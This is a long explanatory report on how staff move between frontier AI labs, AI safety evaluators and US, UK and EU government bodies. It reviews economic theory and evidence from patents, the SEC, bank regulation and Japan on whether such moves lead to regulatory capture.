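# The Movement of Staff Between Frontier AI Labs, Safety Organizations and Government

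## Who moves between AI labs, safety organizations and government

People move regularly between the companies that develop the most capable AI models, the organizations that test those models, and the governments that buy and oversee them. Some observers think these moves bring the state expertise it lacks, since many of the people who understand these systems best learned their trade inside the companies. Others think the moves help the industry capture its overseers. One person's move could do both, so it helps to know who the employers are and what each can do to the others.

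### The employers

A frontier lab is a company that develops the most capable general AI models. OpenAI, Anthropic and Google DeepMind are the best known, and Meta, Microsoft and xAI compete with them. The labs control access to their unreleased models, so anyone who wants to examine one before release has to reach an agreement with the company.

The US government's AI testing center is a small office in the Commerce Department that has had three names in three years. The Biden administration created it in November 2023 as the US AI Safety Institute, inside the National Institute of Standards and Technology (NIST). In June 2025 Commerce Secretary Howard Lutnick turned it into the Center for AI Standards and Innovation (CAISI), which a heading in the department's *Statement from U.S. Secretary of Commerce Howard Lutnick* (2025) described as "pro-innovation, pro-science". In September 2026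 President Trump ordered federal agencies to replace "artificial intelligence" with "superintelligence", so CAISI became the Center for Advancing Innovation and Standards for Super Intelligence (CAISSI). *Trump's superintelligence rebrand causes confusion among federal agencies* (Giella, 2026) reports that the order was still confusing some agencies in December.

The US center for AI safety is a very small office for its job. ABC News' *Staff at the US center for AI safety* (2026) put the center's budget at $10 million a year, about an eighth of what its British counterpart gets. In November 2026 it had no permanent director and had stopped publishing its research, and two former officials said its staff had been asked to report informally to a White House office. However, NIST is taking comments until February 2027 on the center's draft guidance for measuring how much AI improves what a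 person can do.

Rishi Sunak's government founded the British counterpart, UK AISI, in November 2023 as the AI Safety Institute. Keir Starmer's government renamed it the AI Security Institute in February 2025 to mark a tighter focus on crime and national security. The European Union's AI Office, created in 2024 as part of the European Commission, supervises general-purpose AI models under the EU's AI Act.

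The White House is harder to map because influence there depends more on people than on job titles. In June 2026, Axios' *Inside the White House's AI power center* listed the officials then running AI policy. They included Treasury Secretary Scott Bessent, who has no direct charge of AI testing but took Amazon's call when Amazon had safety concerns about Anthropic. David Sacks and Sriram Krishnan, two Silicon Valley figures who had shaped the administration's policy, were stepping back or leaving. In October, Trump added a "Super Intelligence Force", which Open Magazine's *Trump Announces ‘Super Intelligence Force’ to Coordinate US AI Policy* described as a task force to coordinate federal work on AI and dealings with industry. Defense and intelligence agencies are customers of the labs, and one of them, the National Security Agency (NSA), now also assesses the labs' models.

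Independent safety organizations are part of neither the labs nor government. Some, such as METR in California and Apollo Research in London, are evaluators, which test models or audit the companies that make them. Others do research or advocacy. None of them can compel a lab to do anything.

### What a public body can do to a lab

The harm that a compromised official could do depends on the power the official holds, and the public bodies hold very different ones.

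CAISI tests models under voluntary agreements, which labs can decline to sign. According to NIST's *Center for Advancing Innovation and Standards for Super Intelligence (CAISSI)*, CAISI's role is to arrange these agreements with developers and evaluators, run unclassified evaluations for dangers such as cyberattacks and biological or chemical weapons, and help industry write voluntary standards. CDO Magazine's *Center for AI Standards and Innovation Expands Partnerships With Frontier AI Developers* (2026) reported new agreements with Google DeepMind, Microsoft and xAI that cover testing before and after release, and said that CAISI had renegotiated its earlier agreements to fit Lutnick's directives. UK AISI also began without any legal power to demand a model.

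Rule-making is different because a lab cannot decline a rule. The EU AI Act lets the Commission, working through the AI Office, demand documents from a developer, evaluate its models, order it to restrict or withdraw one, and fine it up to 3 percent of worldwide turnover or €15 million, whichever is higher. The Act set August 2026 as the start date for those enforcement powers. No US agency has such explicit powers over frontier models. Executive Order 14409, published in the Federal Register as *Promoting Advanced Artificial Intelligence Innovation and Security* (2026), has the director of the NSA decide which models have strong enough hacking abilities to count as "covered frontier models". Developers may then give the government access for up to 30 days before they release such a model to other trusted partners. The order expressly creates no licensing requirement. According to an analysis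 at Just Security, it could not lawfully have created one alone, because mandatory licensing would need to be based on an existing statute or a new one from Congress.

Governments also have power over AI labs as large customers. Early in 2026 the Defense Department designated Anthropic a supply-chain risk, and Anthropic sued. According to The Verge, the label would bar Anthropic's clients from using its technology in their own work for the department. The designation therefore threatened Anthropic's sales to other customers without a regulator having to find that the company had broken any rule.

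The government has also used export controls, which few people before 2026 would have counted among its powers over a chatbot. On June 12 the Commerce Department ordered Anthropic to suspend access to its two newest models, Claude Fable 5 and Claude Mythos 5, for all foreign nationals, including, according to DW, Anthropic's own foreign employees. The company took both models offline for everyone. Brian Egan, a former legal adviser at the State Department and the National Security Council, described the controls as "unprecedented" in *Legal Considerations Related to the Anthropic “Export Controls Directive”* (2026). According to an essay on the Harvard Law Review's blog, it was doubtful that the export rules fit the case at all, partly because the administration had itself rescinded, in May 2025, the rule that would have put model weights (the numbers that make up a trained model) on the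 control list. Even so, the order worked, and Commerce lifted it after about two weeks, once Anthropic had accepted conditions that included proactively looking for and fixing security risks.

That episode complicates the ranking of powers, because CAISI mattered despite having no power to compel. It stress-tested Anthropic's new safeguards before the controls were lifted, CyberScoop reported. A tester's opinion has little legal force, but it can strongly influence a government colleague who has legal authority. An evaluator's conflict of interest may therefore do more damage than the agreement's "voluntary" label suggests.

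Much of the pressure now has no clear legal form. Stratfor's *From Laissez-Faire to Licensing* (2026) reports that in late June OpenAI confirmed it would first release its GPT-5.6 models only to a limited group of government-vetted organizations, under pressure from the administration. The framework the executive order called for was reportedly complete in early August, but the administration declined to publish it. The Center for American Progress' *The Trump Administration Has Created a De Facto Licensing System* argued that the scheme is voluntary in name only, and Conner's *The Many Open Questions* (2026) noted that outsiders could not tell which models it covers.

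Personal ties are more valuable when government power isn't set out in written rules. Axios' *They screwed us* (2026), on the quarrel behind the export controls, quoted a source close to the administration's thinking as saying that Anthropic and the officials "just speak in different languages." The source is anonymous and comes from one side of the dispute, and Anthropic says it had explicit approval to release the model. But if the source is even half right, a company in Anthropic's position has an obvious reason to hire someone who can communicate well with officials.

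### Four directions

People move in both directions between AI labs and government. *Trump Admin Changes Plan to Tap Former Anthropic Researcher* (The Daily Signal, 2026) reported that in April 2026 the Commerce Department chose Collin Burns, a former OpenAI and Anthropic researcher, to lead CAISI, then picked someone else while he was still going through onboarding. Mariano-Florentino Cuéllar sat on the California Supreme Court until 2021 and joined the state's working group on frontier models in 2024. Social Science Space (2026) reported his move to Anthropic, where he had been a trustee since January.

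Some people leave government and later return. Michael Kratsios was the US chief technology officer in Trump's first term, then an executive at Scale AI, which supplies training data to AI developers. In 2025 he returned to run the White House Office of Science and Technology Policy. People also move directly between labs and evaluators. Beth Barnes, for example, worked at OpenAI before she founded METR.

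The same person can work at a lab, a safety organization and a government agency over a career. Paul Christiano left OpenAI and started a research nonprofit before Commerce Secretary Gina Raimondo named him head of AI safety at the US AI Safety Institute. People also move from one lab to another. *Anthropic's 5 Huge Hires From OpenAI, Google, Microsoft And xAI In 2026* (Haranas, 2026) lists senior examples. These moves raise questions about competition and pay, but neither employer oversees the other.

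### A move, a conflict and capture

Arguments about these careers most often go wrong by confusing four terms. The revolving door is the movement of people between public office and the industry that the office oversees or buys from. Barnes's move is therefore not strictly a revolving-door case, although similar worries can arise when an evaluator's staff come from the labs it tests. A conflict of interest is a private interest or tie that could sway an official's judgement on a public matter. Regulatory capture occurs when a regulated industry steers public decisions away from the public interest and towards its own. State capacity, which defenders of hiring from the labs hope to increase, is a government's ability to understand, decide and carry out what it has set out to do.

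Suppose a researcher leaves a lab for CAISI. A press release is enough to establish that she moved. If she keeps shares in the lab or hopes to return, she has a conflict of interest from her first day on any matter that affects the company. That conflict is a risk, and it exists even if she judges every case impeccably. Capture is an outcome and is much harder to show. It requires evidence that a particular decision served the industry at the public's expense, and that the industry's influence caused it. To attribute the capture to the revolving door, one must also show that the influence came through the people who moved.

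A friendly decision is weak evidence by itself. After the export controls came off, Anthropic said that CAISI's researchers had found its safeguards "extraordinarily strong", a remark that Mitchell (2026) quotes in *SCOOP*. Two months earlier a former Anthropic researcher had been about to run the place, and it is easy to imagine what a critic would have made of that sentence if he had. But the director at the time was Chris Fall, whose earlier government post was at the Energy Department, and the safeguards may simply have been strong. (The words are also Anthropic's summary of CAISI's view, which is not quite the same thing as CAISI's view.)

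CAISI's remit makes the test even harder to apply. NIST describes the office as industry's main point of contact in the government, and its duties include guarding against "burdensome and unnecessary regulation" of American technology by other countries. An official who helps the labs may therefore be doing what elected politicians asked for. Even if the remit is a bad one, or industry lobbied for it, carrying it out faithfully does not mean that an official has been captured.

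Capture can happen without a revolving door. Critics in the ABC News story feared that the White House might have CAISI's findings altered or muted in deference to the tech industry, which could happen even if nobody at CAISI had ever worked for a lab.

### Why shares can matter more than past pay

Labs commonly pay their staff partly in company shares, which vest, meaning that the employee owns them outright after staying for a set time. When a former lab employee joins the government, any shares they still hold are a bigger concern than the very high salary people often bring up. The shares gain or lose value with the company's fortunes, which now depend partly on decisions made in Washington, whereas nothing the official decides can change the salary already paid.

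Haranas put Anthropic's valuation at nearly $1 trillion in July 2026, and its stock market listing was still to come in October, according to Kahn (2026), in *Anthropic adds Harvard astrophysicist Chris Stubbs to the trust*. At $1 trillion, even one hundred-thousandth of the company is worth $10 million. A 5 percent change in the share price would change the value of that stake by $500,000, more than two years' pay at the top of the ordinary federal scale. Until a company lists, its staff can usually sell their shares only in ways that it permits, so a new official who wants to sell quickly may find it hard to do so.

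The interest also extends beyond the holder's former employer. CAISI evaluates Chinese models as well as American ones, and the Office of Senator Budd's *CAISI Letter* (2026) praised it for publicizing how the two compare. An evaluator with shares in any American lab would have a small financial interest in Chinese models performing poorly.

Unvested shares give staff a reason to stay, because anyone who leaves before the vesting date loses them. Jacob Coxon, a researcher who quit Anthropic in September 2026 and warned publicly about the race between the labs, left before his shares had vested. He could therefore say that he had nothing to gain from the company's valuation, as Mills (2026) reported in *Scoop*.

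## How staff movement could bend a regulator towards industry

The best-known argument that an industry can end up running its own regulator is *The theory of economic regulation* (1971), by the Chicago economist George Stigler. It argues that an industry usually obtains its own regulation, which is then "designed and operated primarily for its benefit." Stigler thought of regulation as something politicians sell. Industries want subsidies, limits on new competitors, curbs on substitute products and help with fixing prices, and they give political parties votes and resources in return. In one of his examples, from the early 1930s, railroads were losing short-haul freight to trucks. Texas and Louisiana set a payload limit of 7,000 pounds for trucks that served two or more railroad stations, but allowed 14,000 pounds for trucks that served only one station and so didn't compete with the railroad.

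Jobs play only a small part in Stigler's article. He guessed that much of the reward for leading legislators reaches them outside politics, and that this helps explain why so many are lawyers. Anyone can send business to a congressman's law firm, whereas "a physician would have to be given bribes". He also thought it pointless to scold the Interstate Commerce Commission for favoring the railroads. To get a different commission, one would have to change its political support and reward commissioners for something other than their services to the carriers. He didn't work out how those rewards reached the commissioners. (He didn't use the phrase "regulatory capture" either, as Carrigan and Coglianese, in *George J. Stigler, "The Theory of Economic Regulation"*, point out.)

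Later economists filled in the missing steps, and *Regulatory Capture* (Dal Bó, 2006) reviews their work. It starts from a model with three levels: a government that sets policy, an official who gathers information for it, and a firm that the official oversees. The official has power because she knows things that the government doesn't. The models differ mainly in what might lead her to misuse that power.

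### A stricter definition of capture

Stigler thought that one could infer a regulation's purpose from who gained by it. But almost every policy benefits somebody, so Carpenter and Moss (2014), in *Preventing Regulatory Capture*, require stronger evidence. For them, policy has to favour the industry consistently or repeatedly, rather than in a single decision, and this has to come about "by the intent and action of the industry itself". Anyone who alleges capture should also offer an account of the public interest that could be proved wrong, though the industry's efforts need only plausibly explain an appreciable part of the shift in policy.

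Some famous evidence of capture fails this test. In 1892 Richard Olney, a corporate lawyer, wrote to a railroad president advising him not to seek the abolition of the Interstate Commerce Commission, because the older it got, the more it would take the "business and railroad view of things". Scholars have cited the letter ever since as proof of capture. According to Carpenter and Moss, it shows only that one interested observer expected capture.

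Carpenter and Moss also treat capture as a matter of degree. Under weak capture, industry influence makes a regulation less useful, but the public is still better off with the regulation than without it. Under strong capture, the public would be better off scrapping or replacing it. Stigler worried about rules that keep competitors out, and Carpenter and Moss add "corrosive" capture, in which firms get rules or enforcement weakened.

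Suppose an official goes easy on companies because she hopes one of them will notice and hire her. The public loses just as much as it would under a corrupt deal, but no company has done anything yet, so the definition's requirement of intent isn't met and this doesn't count as capture. It therefore makes sense to ask what might bend an official's decisions before asking whether the result is capture.

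### The pull of a future job

The simplest mechanism is a bargain in which the official is lenient and the firm later hires her at a good salary. In *Conscientious regulation and post-regulatory employment restrictions*, Brezis and Weiss (1997) argue that a firm wants such a deal if it earns more from lax regulation than it spends on the extra wages. This condition can be easy to meet. If one lenient decision is worth $10 million to a company, it could overpay a former official by $300,000 a year for 30 years and still profit, ignoring interest.

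A firm that promises an official a job in return for leniency could break its promise once she has delivered, because no court would enforce the deal. De Chiara and Schwarz (2023), in *A Dynamic Theory of Regulatory Capture*, explain why the promise can hold anyway. In their model, a firm deals with a long line of officials, each of whom can see how it treated the earlier ones. Hiring is public, so hiring a lenient official shows her successors that leniency is rewarded. A bribe can't show them this because it has to stay secret. Nobody needs to discuss the arrangement, so there may be no incriminating emails. The firm can also say it hired the official for her skill, which may be true.

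The model also shows that an official can help the firm just by withholding evidence. A new product brings the firm a benefit *G*, but with probability *q* it causes damage *D* to other people, where *D* > *G* > *qD*. Say that *G* is $10 million, *D* is $50 million and *q* is 10 percent. The expected damage is $5 million, which is less than the benefit, so a government with no further information should approve the product. If the official finds proof that it is dangerous, approval would cost society a net $40 million. She can still get it approved by reporting that she found nothing, which looks the same as an honest search that found nothing.

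Under this mechanism, an official would favor only the particular firm that later hires her, and only if that firm deals with the agency often and cares about the long run, because otherwise its promise of a job isn't credible. De Chiara and Schwarz suggest barring an official from joining the firm only if she reported no evidence against it. But they acknowledge that a firm that can influence how dangerous its product is might underinvest in safety to keep the officials it wants to hire eligible.

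An official with no particular employer in mind may still want the whole industry to think of her as reasonable, and so be a little soft on every company that might hire her. She would also try to avoid limits on the jobs she could take next. ProMarket's *Closing the Revolving Door Comes With Tradeoffs* (2023) reported that the salaries of US officials bunch just below the level that triggers tighter limits on what they may do after leaving, and that the officials just below it pursue fewer enforcement actions.

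If the future job comes with shares, the official may also gain when the company takes risks. *A Regulator's Career Option* (Charles-Cadogan, 2026) treats the job as a call option, which pays if the firm's value rises far enough and costs nothing if it doesn't. Suppose the official earns $300,000 and the job would bring her one ten-thousandth of a $3 billion company, a stake also worth $300,000. She gains nothing by moving. Now suppose the company takes a gamble that leaves it worth either $5 billion or $1 billion, with equal chances. Its average value hasn't changed, but she now has an even chance of gaining $200,000, and if the gamble fails she can stay where she is. The gamble makes her option worth $100,000 on average, which would be a bad incentive for someone whose job is to limit risk.

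### Outlook, contacts and information

An official who has no wish to leave government can still lean towards industry. Kwak (2014), in *Cultural Capture and the Financial Crisis*, argued that regulators tend to adopt the views of people whom they see as part of their own group, people of higher status and people in their social circle. In one of the laboratory experiments he cites, some players received "star" status, supposedly for doing well on a trivia quiz but in fact more or less at random, and other players then offered them more money. He also describes a visit in 2010 to a large financial institution by staff setting up the new US consumer finance bureau. One of the institution's executives introduced himself to someone he took for one of the visitors. The person, who in fact worked for the bank's regulator, replied, "No, I'm one of you."

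Someone hired from industry may already hold the industry's outlook. If so, her bias should show from the start and shouldn't depend on her chances of going back. It may also spread to colleagues who never worked in industry, since her friendships connect them to people who still do. Kwak points out that a better offer would make a purely self-interested official switch sides, but not one who sincerely shares the industry's view. He expects the effect to be strongest where the issues are technical, the industry has high status and the two sides know each other socially, conditions that fit AI fairly well.

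This account is very hard to test. Kwak (2013), in *Tobin Project Book on Regulatory Capture*, wrote that the hard part was telling cultural capture apart from ordinary ideology, and he later accepted that in most cases nobody could prove that it decided the outcome. The experiments are suggestive, but we can't infer from a game with a few dollars at stake how much status sways a bank examiner. Another difficulty is that what an official learned in industry may be correct.

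Even an official who was impartial in office may have contacts that are valuable to a firm when she leaves, because the colleagues she left behind can do it favors. Incerti (2025), in *How firms, bureaucrats, and ministries benefit from the revolving door*, reasons that firms should want only the officials who can deliver such benefits, mostly senior people from ministries that control money or rules. But ministries have their own reasons to find jobs for everyone else. Former officials give a ministry informal influence outside government, and the prospect of a well-paid job later helps it recruit people on modest salaries now. Incerti quotes the head of the British government's legal department as being "all in favor of the so-called revolving door" for that reason.

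The last mechanism is dependence on industry information. An agency may rely on companies for its facts and lack the expertise to check them, or companies may overwhelm it with complicated submissions. Dickinson (2026), in *Law Proofing the Future*, cites this shortage of expertise as one reason agencies that oversee new technologies turn to experts from the industry. A former insider may read a company's submission more skeptically because she used to write them, or she may call her old team and believe what they tell her. If this mechanism operates, agencies with the least expertise of their own should lean furthest towards industry, so hiring insiders who bring that expertise might even reduce the problem.

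Industry influence can also bring regulators useful information. In *Regulatory Capture and Quality*, Tai models capture as a shift in what the official wants, and finds that an interest group can produce more information when it has a chance of causing that shift. Reiss (2014) complained that people presume capture is bad, which makes it harder to understand the effects of close ties between regulators and industry.

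### Why the revolving door might make officials tougher

Che (1995), in *Revolving Doors and the Optimal Tolerance for Agency Collusion*, showed that the prospect of an industry job can improve an official's work. She may study the industry to become more employable, and what she learns also makes her a better regulator. She may also regulate more aggressively to show firms how capable she is, since a company that loses to a skilled government lawyer has good reason to hire her.

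Che also found that even collusion can have a benefit. An official who hopes to trade her silence must first find wrongdoing, so she looks harder for it. Suppose that an official with no such hopes finds 20 percent of violations, and that one who hopes for a deal finds 60 percent. If half of the deals fall through and she then reports what she found, the government learns of 30 percent of violations instead of 20. If three-quarters of the deals succeed, it learns of only 15 percent. The benefit therefore depends on deals failing fairly often, which would be an odd basis for a policy.

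*Behind the Revolving Door* (Salant 1995) models investment by public utilities. A utility can't easily undo its investment in an expensive plant, so its managers may hold off if they fear that regulators will later force its prices down. In the model, investment is minimal when managers and regulators serve fixed terms that end together. Staggered terms and revolving doors can increase it, because each side can then respond to how the other has behaved. An outsider might find it hard to tell this kind of cooperation from capture, since in both cases the regulator treats the firm well and may later work for it.

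A less flattering account, called "regulatory schooling", holds that officials have a reason to make rules complicated because they can later sell their expertise to the companies that have to follow those rules. This predicts more regulation rather than less, which firms may dislike as much as the public does. *Legal Conflicts of Interest of the Revolving Door* (Brezis, 2017) offers a related theory based on a market for "bureaucratic capital", roughly the value of what officials acquire in office. Brezis doubts that capture explains most of the revolving door, and argues that legal conflicts of interest can still distort the economy.

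### A worked example

Whether a future job makes an official softer or tougher depends on what employers reward. Suppose that she could earn $300,000 a year more in industry. Her expected gain is that pay rise times her chance of an offer. If *R* is the rise, and *p*<sub>T</sub> and *p*<sub>L</sub> are her chances of an offer if she is tough or lenient, then her career reward for being tough is (*p*<sub>T</sub> − *p*<sub>L</sub>) × *R*. With invented probabilities, it works out like this:

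| What employers want | Chance if lenient | Chance if tough | Expected gain if lenient | Expected gain if tough |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| A friendly official | 30% | 10% | $90,000 | $30,000 |
| A skilled opponent | 10% | 30% | $30,000 | $90,000 |
| Neither in particular | 20% | 20% | $60,000 | $60,000 |

In the first case being lenient is worth $60,000 a year to her, in the second being tough is worth the same amount, and in the third her career gives her no reason to be either. Doubling the pay rise would double the incentive in the first two cases but wouldn't change which behaviour it rewards. High industry salaries are therefore not enough to show capture, because they make the incentive large without determining whether it rewards leniency or toughness.

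The pay gap still matters, because most officials presumably care about doing the job properly. Suppose this official would give up $50,000 a year to do so. In the first case, leniency is worth $60,000 to her, so she gives in. If the government raised her pay by $100,000, she would gain only $200,000 by moving to industry, leniency would be worth only $40,000, and she would stay honest. But the same raise would also cut the reward for toughness in the second case from $60,000 to $40,000. Anything else that makes the industry job less attractive, such as a long wait before she can start, also reduces the rewards for both leniency and toughness.

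Real officials have more than one kind of potential employer. Suppose the companies she oversees want a friend (first row), while the law firms that defend them want a skilled opponent (second row) but offer a rise of only $200,000. Toughness then costs her $60,000 in expected pay from the companies and gains her $40,000 from the law firms, ignoring the chance that both make an offer. Leniency still pays better, by $20,000, but if the law firms offered a rise of $400,000, toughness would pay better.

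The model's biggest simplification is treating toughness as a single choice. An official could instead win a few famous cases and go easy on matters nobody is watching, which would please both kinds of employer.

### Telling the mechanisms apart

Timing can help distinguish an official who wants an industry job from one who brought a bias from industry. The first should become more lenient as her departure approaches, whereas the second should be lenient all along. According to Dal Bó's review, as quoted by Charles-Cadogan, members of the US communications regulator who went on to industry jobs raised their support for industry by nearly 11 percent in their last year in office. But this isn't conclusive, because an official might come to agree with an industry before deciding to join it.

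Researchers can compare how an official treated her future employer with how she treated similar companies, and with how her colleagues treated that employer. Favors for one company suggest a bargain, while favors for every company fit either a wish to stay employable or a shared outlook. To separate those two, researchers can look at how officials behave when the industry stops hiring, since a recession reduces job prospects without changing the outlook. De Chiara and Schwarz cite evidence that US patent examiners favored their future employers less when outside events had made hiring less likely.

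A change in job prospects is also the best test of whether the revolving door makes officials tougher, because researchers can see whether the same people get tougher when their prospects improve. Finding that tough officials get more industry jobs isn't enough, because an able lawyer will win more cases and receive more offers even if she never thinks about the offers.

A former official's new employer may be paying for her contacts or for her knowledge of complicated rules. If it is paying for her contacts, her value should drop when her old colleagues leave too. Incerti cites research in which the lobbying income of former congressional staff fell sharply once the politician they had worked for left office. Her knowledge of the rules should stay valuable after her colleagues leave, but lose value when the government simplifies those rules. An agency should depend less on industry for information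 once it can run its own tests, regardless of who works there.

Researchers find it hardest to observe whether a lenient decision was wrong. They need a later measure of quality, such as how often approved products turned out to be harmful. If products approved by officials who later joined industry cause no more harm than those approved by their colleagues, and the colleagues rejected many safe products, the lenient officials may simply have had better judgment.

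## What studies of finance, pharmaceuticals, patents and defense found

Patents are the best place to look for officials who favor their future employers, because researchers can see who made each decision, who later hired that person and, to some extent, whether the decision was good. Tabakovic and Wollmann (2018), in *From Revolving Doors to Regulatory Capture?*, linked just over a million US patent applications to the examiners who decided them and to the firms that later hired some of those examiners. Nearly all of these employers were law firms, which file applications for inventors.

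Patent examiners granted 12.6 to 17.6 percent more patents to firms that later hired them, a difference of 8.5 to 11.9 percentage points in an office that approves about 63 percent of applications. The low end of each range comes from the strictest comparison, which adjusts for examiners who are lenient with everyone and firms that do well with every examiner. The patent office assigns applications more or less at random within each technical specialty, so examiners couldn't have produced this pattern by picking easy applications from firms they liked.

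Examiners were also lenient towards firms that might have hired them but didn't. On the strictest comparison, examiners who went on to a job in a given ZIP code had approved applications from the other firms there at a rate 5 percentage points higher. Examiners tended to find jobs near where they had studied, and those who later left had granted more patents to firms near their old universities. Examiners who stayed at the patent office showed no such preference. The favoritism was also strongest in years when firms were hiring, such as 2005, when they took on three times as many examiners as in 2009.

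Patents that examiners granted to their future employers received 21 to 27 percent fewer citations from later patents, so better judgment doesn't seem to explain the examiners' leniency. Citations are a rough measure of quality, but most studies of the revolving door have no measure of quality.

Tabakovic and Wollmann think unspoken understandings are more likely than explicit deals, and point out that a social norm alone would produce the same pattern in the data. They don't think their results alone justify restricting where examiners can work next, because the prospect of a law firm job may attract better examiners and make them work harder.

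An innocent explanation is hard to rule out for financial analysts. Chicago Booth's *Should We Stop Revolving Door* describes research by Ben Lourie, who found that analysts favored their future employers and downgraded those employers' competitors. Lourie sees this as evidence of capture but can't say that analysts traded favorable ratings for jobs. "If your opinion isn't bullish, why would they hire you?" he asks. A company may hire analysts who already like it, rather than ones who changed their opinions to get the job. The same could be true of some patent examiners, but it wouldn't easily explain why their favoritism shrank when firms stopped hiring.

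### Conflicting results at the SEC

Lawyers at the Securities and Exchange Commission (SEC), which polices US securities markets, seem to behave differently. deHaan, Koh and colleagues (2014), in *Does the Revolving Door Affect the SEC's Enforcement Outcomes?*, followed 336 SEC trial lawyers who worked on 284 civil cases about misleading company accounts between 1990 and 2007. About 31 percent of the lawyers later left for private law firms. Because 93 percent of the cases settled, winning or losing was a poor measure of how hard a lawyer had fought, so the researchers looked at the size of the damages, whether criminal proceedings ran alongside the case, and whether the SEC charged the chief executive personally.

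In cases with damages, the SEC lawyers who left for law firms had obtained more money than their colleagues, but they were about as likely to see criminal proceedings or charges against the chief executive. Those who joined firms that often defend clients against the SEC had been tougher on all three measures. Compared with joining a firm in the middle of the range for such work, joining one at the 75th percentile was associated with 28 percent higher damages, a 6.8 percent increase in the likelihood of criminal proceedings and a 7.4 percent increase in the likelihood of charges against the chief executive. This fits the theory that employers want to hire skilled opponents. But some results were weaker for lawyers based in Washington, close to the SEC's senior officials, and for lawyers whose future firms already employed many SEC alumni.

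deHaan and colleagues doubt that these were simply the abler lawyers, because then all the strong lawyers who left should have had tough records, whereas they found tougher results only among those who joined the specialist firms. That argument isn't airtight, since specialist firms may be better than others at recognizing a good SEC litigator.

A more serious problem is that the researchers could see only cases that the SEC had already filed. An official who wanted to do a company a favor could have dropped the investigation before filing. Michael Smallberg, an investigator at a watchdog group, made this objection in the New York Times article *Study Casts Doubt Revolving Door Hurts SEC*. His group had found contacts between current and former SEC staff well before any litigation. deHaan and colleagues tried to test for this indirectly by looking at cases with heavy media coverage, which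 the SEC would have found hard to drop. They found no difference, but acknowledge they couldn't directly examine how the SEC chose its targets.

Kalmenovitz, Vij and Xiao (2023), in *Closing the Revolving Door*, avoided part of this problem by studying officials who were still in government. They measured how salaries bunch just below the threshold for tighter limits on later jobs, which was $172,400 in 2021. In the payroll records of 22 million federal employees, they found bunching in 33 agencies. They estimate that 49 percent of staff in those agencies respond to the incentive, accepting about $6,400 less in pay to avoid the tighter limits.

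The SEC was exempt from this rule until 2013, and its salaries began to cluster only after the exemption ended. SEC attorneys above the threshold, whose outside job prospects had just worsened, then increased their enforcement activity. If they had been enforcing aggressively in the hope of getting law firm jobs, their enforcement should have decreased.

Both studies could be right, because they measure different things. A lawyer might open few cases but fight hard in those that reach court, where future employers can watch her. The attorneys who most wanted industry jobs may also have left or kept their pay below the threshold, so that those above it were the people who already cared most about enforcement.

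Even if the incentive is real, the rule doesn't seem to change behavior much overall. In a simulation, Kalmenovitz and colleagues found that extending the restriction from one year to two would reduce leniency by 0.5 percent and the supply of government workers by 0.13 percent. Abolishing the restriction would increase leniency by 1.7 percent and recruitment by 0.2 percent. The effects are small partly because officials can keep their salaries just under the threshold.

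Kalmenovitz also produced contrary evidence with Duchin and Wang. They found that senior officials who move between government and industry enforce the rules more strictly than their peers, apparently to build a reputation. In *Revolving Elites* (2019), Cox and Thomas consider the research on the SEC's enforcement staff inconclusive and see a different risk of capture. According to CLS Blue Sky Blog's *The Good and Bad of the Revolving Door Depend on Context* (2025), they worry that the heads of SEC divisions may bring cultural biases with them. A study of trial lawyers would not detect this, because a division head can influence which cases the lawyers get to try.

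### Bank regulators

In *The Revolving Door and Worker Flows in Banking Regulation*, Lucca, Seru and Trebbi (2014) collected the career histories of 34,064 people who had worked for US bank regulators from a professional networking site. They reasoned that if officials were trading leniency for jobs, fewer would leave for the private sector when enforcement was strict. Instead, slightly more left, and the number joining the regulators rose by much more. They concluded that the pattern fits regulatory schooling better, since knowledge of the rules is worth most when enforcement is strict.

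This is a weak test of whether individual officials do favors, as Lucca and colleagues more or less admit by calling their evidence "naïve". They knew how many severe orders an agency had issued in each state and year, but not which official had been strict with which bank. After a crackdown, banks may need to hire more people who understand the regulator, and they could still prefer the officials who had been easiest on them.

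The study is more convincing on how long regulators stay. About 88 percent of those who became bank regulators in 1988 stayed for at least three years, compared with 64 percent of those who started two decades later. The median stay was six years, and regulators with advanced degrees left about two years earlier than those without. An agency could therefore lose much of its expertise to industry even if no regulator did favors for banks.

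### What firms gain from hiring officials

Investors seem to think that hiring former regulators benefits a firm. Shive and Forster (2017), in *The Revolving Door for Financial Regulators*, studied executives at US financial firms between 2001 and 2015. When a firm announced hiring a former regulator, its share price rose by an average of 0.6 percent relative to its industry. Such hires are common. Emery and Faccio (2025), in *Exposing the Revolving Door in Executive Branch Agencies*, report that 31 percent of 994 listed financial firms had at least one director or senior executive who came from a financial regulator.

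A higher share price could reflect expected favors or useful expertise. Shive and Forster favor expertise because the firms became safer. In the quarter after a firm made such a hire, the firm-specific part of its share-price volatility fell by about 7.5 percent of its average. Firms also borrowed less relative to their size, and those with former regulators were more likely to have a chief risk officer. None of this happened when the new executive came from an agency that didn't regulate the firm. This suggests that knowledge of a particular regulator matters, although contacts there might too.

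Shive and Forster found little sign of lower fines in the two years before or after a hire. Because they could see just public enforcement, they concluded only that any trading of favors "is not flagrant."

Charles-Cadogan's October 2026 paper argues that the revolving door can make firms riskier through what officials do while still in office. This does not contradict the results above, because Shive and Forster measured what happened after officials had left. The October paper contains no new estimate of anyone's behavior. Charles-Cadogan runs a model with illustrative numbers and uses it to offer a possible but untested explanation for the failures of Lehman Brothers, Silicon Valley Bank and Signature Bank. The paper's evidence that officials value future jobs comes from the payroll study by Kalmenovitz and colleagues.

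In lobbying, the evidence points more clearly to contacts. Blanes i Vidal, Draca and Fons-Rosen (2012) found that former congressional staff's lobbying revenue fell sharply when their old bosses left office. It is less clear what clients had been getting for their money, because researchers who study lobbying often can't observe whether a policy changed.

Japan has unusually good data because, since a 2008 reform, officials have had to report the jobs they take after leaving government. Incerti used these reports to track every first job between 2009 and 2019. Of these jobs, 6,126 were at for-profit firms and 6,314 were at nonprofits or public corporations. Incerti then compared firms that hired officials with similar firms that hadn't. Two to three years after a hire, the hiring firms held about 3 billion yen more in government loans, but the difference had disappeared by the fifth year.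 Only hires from the finance and economy ministries produced the increase. The result for all ministries together loses statistical significance when the firms have to match over two earlier years instead of one.

Incerti checked firms' share prices on the days newspapers announced 47 senior appointments of former officials. Prices rose by about 2.2 percent when the official took a job inside the company, such as adviser or executive, but hardly moved when the official became a director. People Incerti interviewed said former officials brought connections more than technical or managerial skill.

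Nonprofits also received more valuable government contracts when former officials were among their directors. One forestry foundation hired 41 people from the agriculture ministry over the period and received 305 contracts from it, worth over 2.5 billion yen. The data probably leave out some of the closest relationships, because they cover only officials' first jobs after leaving government, and Japanese officials must wait two years before joining an organization they directly oversaw.

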